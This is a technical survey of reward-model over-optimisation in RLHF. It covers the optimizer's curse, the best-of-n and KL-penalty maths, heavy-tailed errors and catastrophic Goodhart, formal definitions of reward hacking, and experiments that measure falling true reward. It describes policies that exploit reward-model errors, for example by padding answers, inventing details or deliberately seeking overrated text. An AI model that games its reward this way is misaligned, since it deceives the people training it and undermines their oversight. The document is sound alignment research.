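*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) gave the effect its name. It considers an analyst who estimates the value of several options and picks the one with the highest estimate. Suppose three options are all worth zero, and each estimate has an independent normal error with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Each estimate is unbiased, but the highest of the three averages 0.85, so the chosen option is worth on average 0.85 less than its estimate. With 30 options, the gap is about 2 (*The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*). The gap is smaller when the true values lie further apart, and this pattern still held after a correction to the paper (Smith and Winkler, 2007) replaced some faulty simulation results. Statisticians call a closely related problem the winner's curse. *Inference on Winners* (Andrews,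 Kitagawa and McCloskey, 2019) gives the example of picking the best policy in a randomised trial, where the conventional estimate of that policy's effectiveness is biased.

Step 3 holds if the reward model's error is independent of quality. Among responses of the same quality, those with more positive errors have higher scores, so favouring high scores favours more positive errors. The step can fail if the error depends on quality. For example, if a reward model scores every response at exactly half its quality, its errors are negative for the best responses, and the proxy understates the gain from selection.

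Selecting for high scores also selects for quality, because among responses with the same error, the better ones score higher. If the error is independent of quality across the reference policy's responses, neither best-of-n nor the KL-penalised optimum can have a lower average true reward than the reference policy. The four steps therefore predict that true reward will fall short of the score, but predicting that it will fall below the reference policy's average requires a further premise.

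### Normal errors

Suppose that quality and error are independent across the reference policy's responses, and both are normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The proxy reward then has a standard deviation of $\sqrt2$, or 1.41. The highest of 1,000 standard normal draws averages 3.24, so the best of 1,000 responses has an average proxy reward of $1.41 \times 3.24$, or about 4.6. Gao and colleagues give the formula for the expected quality of a response with proxy reward $u$:

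$$\mathbb{E}[V \mid U=u] = \mathbb{E}[V] + \big(u-\mathbb{E}[U]\big)\,\frac{\operatorname{Var}(V)}{\operatorname{Var}(V)+\operatorname{Var}(X)}.$$

The fraction is one half here, so the chosen response has an average true reward of 2.3. With a perfect reward model, the average would be 3.2.

The true reward still rises with $n$, because it is always half of a number that rises. Gao and colleagues conclude that this mechanism alone cannot make the true reward fall. The conclusion also holds for many non-normal errors. A higher score never means lower expected quality if the error is independent of quality and the logarithm of its density is concave, as it is for logistic and uniform errors.

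With a KL penalty, independent errors leave the optimal policy with the same true reward that a perfect reward model would produce at the same $\beta$, but they make it drift further from the reference policy. The optimal policy multiplies the probability of each response by $\exp(U/\beta)$, which equals $\exp(V/\beta)\exp(X/\beta)$. The second factor is independent of quality, so it does not affect the distribution of quality. In the normal example, the true reward rises by $1/\beta$ and the proxy reward by $2/\beta$. The KL divergence is $1/\beta^2$ nats, twice what it would be with a perfect reward model.

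Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derive a limit on the gain that applies to any policy when the true rewards of different responses are independent normal variables with standard deviation $\sigma$. With a KL divergence of at most $K$ and $M$ comparisons, the gain in true reward is at most

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}},$$

where $p$ is the fraction of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. The comparisons involve at most $2M$ different responses and reveal nothing about the rest, so the policy can do no better than pick the best of the relevant ones among them. With $p=1$ and $\sigma=1$, the data limit is 3.9 for a thousand comparisons and 5.4 for a million. Once $K$ exceeds the logarithm, further drift cannot raise the limit. A real reward model does generalise from one response to another, which this model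 represents only crudely, through $p$.

### When the true reward falls

Suppose the reward model from the normal example also has a glitch that adds 10 points to one response in a thousand, regardless of quality. The table shows average rewards for best-of-n with and without the glitch.

| $n$ | Perfect reward model | Normal error: proxy | Normal error: true | With glitch: proxy | With glitch: true |
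|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 2.25 | 1.08 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 4.16 | 1.61 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 8.26 | 0.97 |
| 10,000 | 3.85 | 5.45 | 2.72 | 12.13 | 1.06 |

At $n=1{,}000$, a glitched response appears among the draws 63% of the time and is almost always selected when it does. The true reward falls from 1.61 to 0.97 while the proxy reward doubles. The true reward doesn't fall below the reference policy's average of 0, because the glitch is independent of quality. By $n=10{,}000$ it has begun to recover, because the draws now include about ten glitched responses, and the one with the highest proxy reward tends to be good.

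The glitch raises the reward model's mean squared error only from 1.0 to 1.1, so an average over ordinary responses would hardly reveal it. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues, 2025) therefore analyses best-of-n with an adjustable measure of error, which ranges from the mean squared error to the largest squared error on any response that the reference policy can generate.

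The true reward can also fall without any glitch if the error depends on quality. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso describe such a case in a footnote to *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024). Quality is standard normal. The reward model scores a response correctly if its quality is more than one standard deviation from the average, and otherwise makes a normal error with mean 0 and standard deviation 2, so it is unbiased at every level of quality. Suppose a policy keeps only responses that score above 4. About one response in 32,000 passes because its quality is that high, while about one in 55 is middling (within one standard deviation of the average) and passes because of a large positive error. Almost everything the policy keeps is therefore middling. The average true reward is 0.57 with a threshold of 2 and 0.32 with a threshold of 4. Kwa and colleagues state that it tends to 0 as the threshold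 rises. The limit is actually 1, because the better middling responses need a smaller error to pass, but they are right that raising the threshold does not select the excellent responses that the reward model scores correctly.

Dependence between quality and error does not by itself make optimisation harmful. If the two are jointly normal, the KL-penalised optimum raises the true reward by $\operatorname{Cov}(V,U)/\beta$. This gain is positive whenever the proxy and the true reward are positively correlated, however weakly, and it grows as $\beta$ shrinks. A positively correlated proxy can therefore do harm only if its relation to quality is different among the highest-scoring responses than among the rest.

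Reinforcement learning can also make the policy produce text that the reference policy almost never writes. The reward model has to extrapolate on such text, and the correlation measured on ordinary responses is little evidence of its accuracy there. Gao and colleagues give the example of a reward model trained on answers whose quality always rises with length. It learns that longer is better, and keeps rewarding length even when more text no longer helps.

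### Heavy tails and the drift penalty

A drift penalty is meant to keep the policy away from such text. Kwa and colleagues proved that it can fail to do so if the error has a heavy tail, which means that for every $t>0$,

$$\lim_{x\to\infty} e^{tx}\,P(X>x) = \infty.$$

In words, the probability of an error larger than $x$ falls more slowly than any exponential function of $x$. Financial returns behave this way, unlike normally distributed errors.

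The construction takes the responses whose errors exceed a very high value $t$ and raises their total probability to $c/t$. This adds at least about $c$ to the average proxy reward, however large $t$ is. The resulting KL divergence is roughly the new probability times the logarithm of the factor by which it rose. The table compares a heavy tail, where $P(X>t)=t^{-3}$, with an exponential tail, where $P(X>t)=e^{-t}$, for $c=10$.

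| Tail of the error | $t$ | New probability of an error above $t$ | Gain in proxy reward | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $t^{-3}$ | 1,000 | 1% | 15 | 0.15 |
| $t^{-3}$ | 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 15 | 0.0003 |
| $e^{-t}$ | 1,000 | 1% | 10 | 9.9 |
| $e^{-t}$ | 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 10 | 10.0 |

With the heavy tail, the policy can reach the same reward with arbitrarily little drift by using rarer and more extreme errors. With the exponential tail, it still needs about 10 nats. Kwa and colleagues also proved that the average of a light-tailed quantity can barely change when the KL divergence is close to zero. If quality is light-tailed and the error is heavy-tailed, a policy can therefore have an enormous proxy reward, almost no measurable drift and a true reward no higher than the reference policy's, an outcome they call catastrophic Goodhart. The result applies to language models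 because the reward depends only on the finished text.

A larger $\beta$ doesn't help when the reward is heavy-tailed, because the normalising constant $Z(x)$ in the exact solution is infinite for every $\beta$, so the penalised objective has no maximum. Real policies choose from a finite set of texts, so their reward distributions are never truly heavy-tailed, but a distribution can still resemble a heavy-tailed one over the whole relevant range.

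The theorem shows that such policies exist, but training may not find them. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that the reward and the KL divergence would grow together, in which case the true reward might grow too. They are more worried about training with a fixed limit on the KL divergence, where a policy might do best by occasionally producing the most overrated text it can.

A similar contrast holds for a policy that keeps only responses whose reward is above a threshold, provided that error and quality are independent. If the error has a sufficiently heavier tail than quality, the average quality of the accepted responses returns to the reference average as the threshold rises. This happens because an extremely high reward, which is the sum of quality and error, most likely comes from a huge error and ordinary quality. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*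 (2024) reports that with a power-law error of this kind, the proxy and the goal are negatively correlated among the top scores, whereas normally distributed errors have only a weak effect.

If instead the error's tail is thinner than every exponential and quality has no upper limit, the average quality of the accepted responses grows without bound. Kwa and colleagues also give a light-tailed result for the KL penalty. They leave independence out of the theorem's statement but say in their discussion that it is needed. Both results describe only the limit of ever-stronger optimisation. The glitch in the earlier table is independent of quality and light-tailed, yet the true reward still fell as the number of draws rose from 100 to 1,000.

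### Evidence from real reward models

Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in the scores of two open reward models, a 1.4-billion-parameter model built on Pythia and the 7-billion-parameter Starling. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens and 16,000 short texts written by a Llama chat model. The Pythia model's scores on random tokens and Starling's scores on the Llama texts were approximately normal. Starling's scores on random tokens were ambiguous, with an outlier that could indicate a heavy tail.

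Random samples reveal little about errors rarer than one in tens of thousands, so the researchers also used a search algorithm to find token sequences with high rewards. The best sequence for Starling scored only about 2 points above the Llama model's average and was extremely improbable, with a log-probability of about −1,340. A policy that wrote it 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35 nats and gain only about 0.02 points of reward, whereas a heavy-tailed reward would allow a large gain with little divergence.

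This is decent evidence against catastrophic Goodhart in these two models, but weaker evidence about reward models in general, since both were fairly small and the search covered a tiny part of the possible text. The measurements were also of the reward, not its errors, and a light-tailed reward suggests but doesn't prove that the errors are light-tailed.

This result does not explain why Gao and colleagues saw gold reward fall under heavy optimisation, since light-tailed independent errors should not cause that in the limit. Kwa and colleagues' preferred explanation is that the errors depend on quality, because text that exploits a reward model also tends to be bad. They also allow that OpenAI's reward models may have had heavier tails than the open ones. The evidence on surface features supports dependence, because a policy that pads its answers or invents supporting details gains proxy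 reward by making the text worse.

### Maximum likelihood and the posterior mean

Maximum likelihood is vulnerable to the optimiser's curse because it does not account for how plausible a score was before anyone saw the data. With plenty of data, a maximum-likelihood estimate is roughly unbiased, meaning that if a response's true reward is 3, its estimates average about 3 over repeated datasets. Avoiding the curse when selecting responses by estimated reward requires the converse, that true rewards average 3 among responses with an estimate of 3, and unbiasedness does not guarantee this.

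Smith and Winkler's remedy, which *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* quotes, is Bayesian. The analyst first chooses a prior, a probability distribution for the true values before seeing any estimates, and a model of the noise in the estimates. Bayes' rule then gives a posterior distribution for each true value, and the analyst ranks the options by the means of these posteriors. If the prior is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation $\tau$, and the estimate has a normal error with standard deviation $s$, then

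$$\text{posterior mean} = \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+s^2}\times\text{estimate}.$$

Suppose $\tau=1$. One response has an estimated reward of 3 with an error standard deviation of 2, and another has an estimate of 1.5 with an error standard deviation of 0.5. Their posterior means are $3/5=0.6$ and $1.5/1.25=1.2$. Ranking by the maximum-likelihood estimate therefore selects the first response, even though the second has twice the expected true reward.

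Scoring responses by their posterior mean avoids disappointment because, given the data, the expected true value of each response is its posterior mean. The choice depends only on the data, so this is also true of the chosen response, however many candidates there were.

In the normal example with 1,000 draws, every error has the same standard deviation, so the posterior mean is half the proxy reward for every response. The same response still ranks first, but its predicted true reward is 2.3 instead of 4.6. In reinforcement learning, halving the rewards has the same effect as doubling $\beta$. Shrinkage changes the order of responses only when some scores are more certain than others. This is usual in reward modelling, where annotators compare some kinds of response far more often than others.

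The Bradley-Terry model shows the same pattern. Suppose one response has won its only comparison against an opponent with a known score of 0, and another has won 73 of 100 comparisons against the same opponent. The maximum-likelihood score is infinite for the first response and 0.99 for the second. With a standard normal prior, the posterior means are about 0.41 for the first and 0.96 for the second, so the well-tested response ranks higher.

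Developers can approximate a prior by penalising large scores. The penalty $\frac{\alpha}{2}\sum_i r_i^2$ corresponds to a normal prior with variance $1/\alpha$, and the penalised fit is the peak of the posterior instead of its mean. In the earlier example where response C won its only comparison by luck, a penalty of $\alpha=0.1$ left C in first place. That penalty corresponds to a prior variance of 10, but the true scores had a variance of about 0.2.

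The protection thus depends on a correct prior, which the developer has no way to look up. A prior wider than the true distribution removes only part of the bias. If the developer in the normal example assumes that quality has a standard deviation of 2 instead of 1, the shrinkage factor is 0.8 instead of 0.5. The best of 1,000 then has a forecast of 3.7 and a true reward of 2.3.

The noise model also has to be correct, and more data doesn't fix a wrong one. In the earlier example, annotators saw a flattering agreement as 1.5 points better than it was. If the noise model treats their errors as unbiased, the posterior concentrates on the wrong score gap as comparisons accumulate and the prior loses influence. Bayesian shrinkage corrects for random error in the data, and pessimistic estimation goes further by acting on the worst plausible score, but neither corrects a bias that the statistical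 model leaves out.

### Two definitions of reward hacking

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, proposed the first formal definition. Let $J_1(\pi)$ and $J_2(\pi)$ be the average rewards of a policy $\pi$ under two reward functions. The pair is hackable, relative to a set of policies, if the set contains $\pi$ and $\pi'$ with

$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi').$$

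So a proxy is hackable if some change of policy raises the proxy reward and lowers the true reward.

Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 point. A proxy that gives 1 point each for the attic and the bedroom and ignores the kitchen is unhackable, because no choice of rooms scores higher than another on the proxy but lower on the true reward. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic alone above cleaning the other two rooms, which are worth more together. Whether a proxy can safely ignore differences in the rooms' values depends on the size of those differences. If the rooms are worth 1, 1.5 and 2 points, a proxy that gives 1 point for each is unhackable. If the kitchen is worth 3 instead, the same proxy is hackable, because it ranks the attic and bedroom together above the more valuable kitchen.

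These results assume that the robot cleans a fixed set of rooms. If it can randomise, even the first proxy becomes hackable. Cleaning only the attic has a proxy reward of 1 and a true reward of 1. Cleaning the kitchen every day and the bedroom nine days in ten has a lower proxy reward, 0.9, but a higher true reward, 1.9. Skalse and colleagues proved that, over all randomising policies, two reward functions are unhackable only if they rank every policy the same way or one of them is constant. The same is true when only nearly optimal or nearly deterministic policies are considered.

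For a finite set of policies, they proved that there are always unhackable proxies that rank the policies differently from the true reward. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) found that this theorem needs one more condition, which excludes sets of policies whose behaviour varies along a single line. The correction matters little for language models, because they randomise over responses.

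Almost every learned reward is therefore hackable in this sense, including the harmless one with normal errors. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that the definition is strict and that a hackable reward is far from certain to be hacked. Under the definition, a policy with low proxy reward and high true reward counts as evidence against the proxy, even if training would never reach that policy.

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, instead define reward hacking relative to a starting policy. The proxy must correlate positively with the true reward across that policy's behaviour, which excludes proxies that were never sensible. Reward hacking then occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy has a lower true reward than the starting policy. In their traffic simulation, the proxy was average speed and the true measure was total commuting time. The two agree under ordinary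 human driving, but the optimised cars blocked the motorway's on-ramps so that traffic already on the motorway could move fast. In an RLHF experiment, where a larger reward model supplied the true reward, optimising the proxy without restriction lowered the true reward from 16.4 to 9.2.

The opening example, with an adequate response A, a good response B and a polished but false response C, shows how the two definitions differ. The reference policy writes C only 1% of the time, so the proxy and the true reward have a correlation of 0.80. As $\beta$ falls, the true reward rises from 1.28 to a peak of about 1.50 and then declines. The table applies both definitions to this example and to the two best-of-n examples.

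| Example | Hackable (Skalse and colleagues) | True reward past its peak | Reward hacking (Laidlaw and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal error, any $n$ | Yes | No | No |
| Rare glitch, $n=1{,}000$ | Yes | Yes | No |
| A, B and C at $\beta=0.4$ | Yes | Yes (1.36) | No |
| A, B and C at $\beta=0.25$ | Yes | Yes (0.70) | Yes |

At $\beta=0.4$ the policy writes the false response 26% of the time, and most people would call that reward hacking. Laidlaw and colleagues do not count it, because the policy is still better than the reference policy on average. Their definition also excludes catastrophic Goodhart with independent errors, where the true reward returns to the reference level without going below it.

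The definition does support a guarantee. Let $\rho$ be the correlation under the reference policy, $\Delta_U$ and $\Delta_V$ the gains in proxy and true reward, and $\sigma_U$ and $\sigma_V$ the standard deviations of the two rewards. Laidlaw and colleagues proved that

$$\frac{\Delta_V}{\sigma_V} \;\ge\; \frac{1}{\rho}\left(\frac{\Delta_U}{\sigma_U} - \sqrt{(1-\rho^2)\,\chi^2}\right), \qquad \chi^2 = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\!\left[\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right]-1.$$

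The chi-squared divergence $\chi^2$ also measures drift. It averages the ratio of probabilities, whereas the KL divergence averages the logarithm of that ratio, so $\chi^2$ puts a much heavier penalty on responses that were very rare before optimisation. In the example with A, B and C, lowering $\beta$ from 1 to 0.25 raises $\chi^2$ from 0.39 to 41 and the KL divergence from 0.15 to 2.7. At $\beta=1$ the theorem guarantees a gain in true reward of at least 0.13, and the actual gain is 0.18. At $\beta=0.25$ it guarantees only that the loss is at most 0.62, and the actual loss is 0.58.

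Laidlaw and colleagues therefore recommend a penalty on the chi-squared divergence. In their RLHF experiment, the best chi-squared penalty reached a true reward of 16.94, compared with 16.81 for the best KL penalty. The difference is smaller than the variation between training runs with the KL penalty, so the experiment shows at most a slight advantage. Applying the theorem also requires the correlation $\rho$, which a developer can only estimate because nobody observes the true reward.

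### Four variants of Goodhart's law

Researchers often describe these failures as examples of Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to break down when people use them for control. In 2018 David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant distinguished four mechanisms behind the law. *Embedded Agency* (2019) and *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) summarise these mechanisms.

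Regressional Goodhart, or the optimiser's curse, occurs when the proxy is imperfectly correlated with the goal, so selecting on the proxy also selects for noise. *Embedded Agency* gives the example of choosing basketball players by height alone, and describes this variant as the easiest to beat, by using Bayes' rule. That is right in principle, but it assumes the correct prior and noise model.

In extremal Goodhart, optimisation pushes the policy outside the range where the proxy and the goal were correlated. Response C is a small example, because it hardly affects the correlation until the policy begins to favour it. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in gold reward in their experiments mainly to extremal Goodhart.

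Causal Goodhart occurs when the proxy and the goal are correlated but changing the proxy does not change the goal. For example, informative answers tend to be long, but padding an answer does not make it more informative. Gao and colleagues expect this to look much like the regressional variant in measurements, because the proxy reward rises while quality rises less or not at all. The boundaries between variants are loose, and Gao and colleagues use answer length to illustrate both the causal and the extremal variants. The case is causal if padding adds nothing, and also extremal if answers become so long that people dislike them.

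In adversarial Goodhart, an agent deliberately manipulates the proxy. The calculations above don't involve intent, because best-of-n exploits a reward model's errors just by sorting responses by their scores. A policy that understood its reward model could search for errors that random sampling would almost never find. Gao and colleagues thought the models in their 2022 experiments were too weak to do this, and warned that the trends they measured might not hold for models that could.

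## Experiments that measure over-optimisation

In theory, optimising a policy against a reward model can make the true reward keep rising, level off, or peak and then fall, depending on how the reward model's errors relate to quality. To find out which happens, researchers need to measure the true reward during optimisation.

### Replacing the annotators with a model

Most of these experiments use the gold-reward design, which replaces the annotators with a fixed reward model. This gold model scores pairs of responses from the reference policy, and the higher-scoring response in each pair is usually labelled as preferred. The proxy is trained only on these labels. The difference between the gold and proxy scores then measures the proxy's error at each stage of optimisation.

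Human annotators contradict themselves and each other, and they share misjudgements. The design leaves out both features, because the labels always favour the response with the higher gold score and that score is correct by definition. Gao and colleagues call the omission of shared misjudgements the main limitation of their study. They add that reward models may be too similar to one another for the results to apply to human labels. A proxy that misjudges the same responses as the gold model looks more accurate than it is.

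### How the gold reward rises and falls

Gao and colleagues used InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model as the gold model and trained proxies with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. In the main experiment, they trained each proxy on 90,000 comparisons. The policy usually had 1.2 billion parameters, and they optimised it by best-of-n or by PPO without a KL penalty.

The gold reward first rose and then fell. Writing $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence, they found that two formulas described the average curves well:

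$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha-\beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha-\beta\log d).$$

Here $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are fitted constants that differ between methods, and this $\beta$ is not the coefficient of the KL penalty. The square root is a natural scale because, when quality and error are independent and normal, the true reward under the KL-penalised optimum grows in proportion to $d$. A purely regressional error would therefore give a straight line, and $\beta$ measures how much the observed curve bends away from that line. The second formula has an infinite slope at $d=0$, so it cannot be right for very small amounts of optimisation.

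Setting the slopes to zero gives the position and height of each peak.

| | Best-of-n | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Distance $d$ at the peak | $\alpha/2\beta$ | $e^{\alpha/\beta-1}$ |
| Gold reward at the peak | $\alpha^2/4\beta$ | $\beta\,e^{\alpha/\beta-1}$ |
| Distance at which the whole gain is lost | $\alpha/\beta$ | $e^{\alpha/\beta}$ |

According to these formulas, best-of-n loses its entire gain when the KL divergence reaches four times its value at the peak, and reinforcement learning does so at about 7.4 times.

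Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results up to $n=1{,}000$ (about 6 nats), and it then predicted the results up to $n=60{,}000$ (about 10 nats). They found no satisfactory formula for the proxy reward, which kept growing roughly in proportion to $d$.

Larger proxies did better. For reinforcement learning, $\alpha$ was nearly the same at every size, while $\beta$ fell steadily as the logarithm of the number of parameters increased. The peak gold reward depends exponentially on $\alpha/\beta$, so reducing $\beta$ by a fifth, from $0.5\alpha$ to $0.4\alpha$, raises the peak by about a third.

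More data also raised the gold reward and reduced the decline, but Gao and colleagues found no clean formula for this effect. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size barely beat chance, where giving both answers a probability of 50% yields a loss of 0.693. Repeating the data barely helped. One pass through 2,000 comparisons brought the loss on held-out comparisons to 0.686 and four passes brought it to 0.684, whereas one pass through 8,000 different comparisons brought it to 0.655.

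A 6-billion-parameter policy reached its peak gold reward at almost the same KL divergence as a 1.2-billion-parameter one, with almost the same gap between proxy and gold reward, even though a more capable policy might be expected to exploit a reward model faster. The larger policy gained less from optimisation because it started with a higher gold reward. The comparison covers only two policy sizes, so it is weak evidence about much larger models.

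Reinforcement learning needed far more KL divergence than best-of-n, both to reach its peak gold reward and to over-optimise past it. A policy can change in ways that affect neither the proxy reward nor the gold reward, which adds divergence without adding optimisation. Gao and colleagues therefore advise against using KL divergence to compare how hard different methods optimise. When they plotted gold reward against proxy reward instead, the two methods looked much more alike, although reinforcement learning peaked somewhat higher.

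Their most surprising result was that policies trained with a KL penalty had a higher proxy reward at a given divergence than policies trained without it, but no higher gold reward. The extra proxy reward was therefore all error. The penalty limited how far the policy drifted, much as stopping training earlier would have done. This can still be useful if it stops the policy near the peak of the gold reward. Gao and colleagues warn that the result may depend on their training settings. Even without the penalty, PPO limits how much the policy changes from one update to the next.

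The averages hide erratic behaviour on single prompts. In one example, a small proxy with 12 million parameters scored responses to the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Its top choice out of 10 responses was "A sponge", with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. Its top choice out of 100 was a description of a tornado, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. Its top choice out of 30,000 was about a pothole that lets water in and damages vehicles. This response had a gold score of 0.55, higher than the correct answer's, so it counts as an improvement in the experiment.

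The gold reward does not always decline within the range of optimisation that researchers test. Aminian and colleagues applied best-of-n to a 1-billion-parameter model with two different reward models, and used a separate language model to judge the results. With the weaker reward model, quality declined at large $n$. Choosing among the $n$ responses at random, with higher-scoring responses more likely to be chosen, reduced the decline.

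### What more comparisons buy

In *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, Aouad and colleagues look for the missing formula for how true reward depends on the amount of data. They start from their upper bound on the gain in true reward, $\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$, where $K$ is the allowed KL divergence, $M$ the number of comparisons and $p$ the fraction of responses relevant to a prompt. The proof treats the KL and comparison budgets separately.

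The limit from divergence rests on a standard inequality. For any quantity $f$,

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[f] \le D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) + \log \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[e^{f}].$$

Let $f=t(r-\mu)$, where $r$ is the true reward, $\mu$ is its mean and $t$ is any positive number. The rewards are normal and the reference policy chooses without regard to them, so the last term is at most $t^2\sigma^2/2$. Dividing by $t$ shows that the gain is at most $K/t+t\sigma^2/2$. This bound is smallest at $t=\sqrt{2K}/\sigma$, where it equals $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$.

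The limit from data holds because the policy can do no better than pick the best of the roughly $2pM$ relevant responses that annotators compared. The same kind of calculation with $t$ shows that the expected maximum of that many normal rewards exceeds $\mu$ by at most $\sigma\sqrt{2\log(1+2pM)}$.

Aouad and colleagues also prove that a policy can come close to the limit. They compare every pair among $\sqrt{2M}$ responses, which uses the $M$ comparisons and gives a full ranking of those responses. The policy then picks the best from a random subset of about $e^K$ relevant responses. Because this ranks only $\sqrt{2M}$ responses instead of $2M$, the logarithm is about half as large, and for large budgets the gain is within a factor of $\sqrt2$ of the limit. The gain can grow at the same rate with noisy Bradley-Terry labels.

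The theory explains why the gain levels off, but not why it falls. In the construction, the proxy is the posterior mean of the true reward, so a policy's expected true reward equals its expected proxy reward, and loosening the limit on divergence can't lower either one. True reward can fall only if the proxy uses the data less well, as a neural network fitted by maximum likelihood may. Aouad and colleagues advise developers to let $K$ grow with $\log(pM)$. The theorem shows that diverging further brings no benefit, but the evidence that it does harm comes from experiments.

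The table gives the limit for $\sigma=1$ and $p=1$, together with the divergence at which data becomes the tighter constraint.

| Comparisons | Limit on the gain | Added by the last tenfold increase | Useful divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3.90 | | 7.6 |
| 10,000 | 4.45 | 0.55 | 9.9 |
| 100,000 | 4.94 | 0.49 | 12.2 |
| 1,000,000 | 5.39 | 0.45 | 14.5 |

Ten times as much data raises the limit by 14% at first and by 9% in the last row, and lets the policy use another 2.3 nats. Extra data raises the limit by a larger percentage when less of the data applies to each prompt. With $p=0.01$, going from 1,000 to 10,000 comparisons raises the limit by about a third, from 2.5 to 3.3.

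To test the formula, Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter gold model based on Llama and proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen model wrote 600 responses to each of 1,000 prompts from a public chatbot arena, giving 300 comparisons per prompt. They trained the proxies on 2 to 1,000 of these prompts, or 600 to 300,000 comparisons. They then drew 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts, applied best-of-n for $n$ up to 8,192 (about 8 nats), and recorded the highest average gold reward each proxy reached.

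They fitted four formulas of the form $a+b\,f(M)$ to these peaks, and the table shows the share of the variation that each explained. In the noisy runs, the gold model's scores set the odds of each label, and about a third of the labels favoured the response with the lower gold score. Tilting, a substitute for reinforcement learning, reweights the 8,192 responses in proportion to the exponential of their scaled proxy reward.

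| Proxy, labels and method | $\sqrt{\log M}$ | $\log M$ | $\sqrt M$ | $M$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B, exact, best-of-n | 0.992 | 0.990 | 0.803 | 0.571 |
| 0.6B, noisy, best-of-n | 0.951 | 0.954 | 0.775 | 0.537 |
| 1.7B, noisy, best-of-n | 0.963 | 0.957 | 0.743 | 0.511 |
| 4B, exact, tilting | 0.970 | 0.963 | 0.721 | 0.476 |

The results clearly rule out growth in proportion to $M$ or $\sqrt M$. The choice between $\sqrt{\log M}$ and $\log M$ is much less certain. For the smallest proxy, $\log M$ fitted almost as well as $\sqrt{\log M}$ with exact labels and slightly better with noisy ones. Statistical tests favoured $\sqrt{\log M}$ for the two larger proxies with exact labels. The two formulas are hard to tell apart because, if they agree at 600 and 300,000 comparisons, they differ between those points by at most about 4% of the total rise.

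On the $\sqrt{\log M}$ curve, going from 600 to 6,000 comparisons gives 41% of the improvement seen between 600 and 300,000, and going from 30,000 to 300,000 gives 33%. Another tenfold increase would add 30% of that same improvement, or 37% if $\log M$ is the right formula. Under either formula, a developer needs ten times as many comparisons for each similar gain.

The theory matches the experiment less closely than the fits suggest. All the responses in the test answered new prompts, so annotators had compared none of them. Taken literally, the theory would then predict no gain, but the reward models evidently generalised from one prompt to another. The experiment added data only by adding prompts, so it doesn't show the effect of more comparisons per prompt. Each peak was found using the gold model, which a developer with real annotators would not have. Aouad and colleagues leave tests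 with human preferences and with trained policies to future work.

### Over-optimisation without a reward model

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) has no separate reward model to exploit, but Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found the same rise and fall in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*. They trained Pythia language models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on comparisons of Reddit summaries, using seven values of the drift penalty. GPT-4 then compared the models' summaries with those in the dataset.

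"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms" tested DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC. IPO pulls the margin between the preferred and rejected responses towards a fixed target, and SLiC stops widening the margin once it is large enough. With all three, loosening the penalty on drifting from the starting model first raised the win rate and then lowered it. Under loose penalties, the policies often performed best a quarter of the way through the first pass over the data, so the decline does not require repeated training on the same examples. The smallest model drifted furthest and began to decline almost at once. The largest model showed little or no decline with IPO.

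Rafailov and colleagues fitted Gao's formula for reinforcement learning to the win rates, and its error was half that of a quadratic in the KL divergence. But a quadratic in $d$, the form of Gao's best-of-n formula, fitted about as well. The data therefore support a peak followed by a decline, but they don't establish which formula is correct. GPT-4's judgements may also differ from those of the people who compared the summaries, which could account for part of the decline. Longer summaries don't fully explain it, because the decline remained after a correction for length.

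The cause is different in ordinary RLHF, where an unfamiliar response becomes common because the reward model overrates it. DPO's likelihood does not determine the probabilities of uncompared responses, so a policy can drift towards them without any model scoring them highly. To test whether this happens in training, Rafailov and colleagues first trained a small network to imitate one sequence of actions, then trained it on a single preference for that sequence over another. Under all three methods, the probability of both sequences fell, and some sequences outside the data became substantially more likely.

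### Measurements with human judges

*AlpacaFarm* (2023) tested the effect of an overly consistent gold annotator. Sixteen crowdworkers compared responses from a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model, and human judges evaluated the policies trained on their choices. As optimisation increased, the win rates rose and then fell. When *AlpacaFarm* instead used GPT-4 with a single fixed prompt as both annotator and judge, win rates no longer fell, and best-of-1,024 looked much better than PPO. Human judges had ranked PPO higher, with a win rate of 55% against 51% for best-of-1,024 when each was compared with the same OpenAI model.

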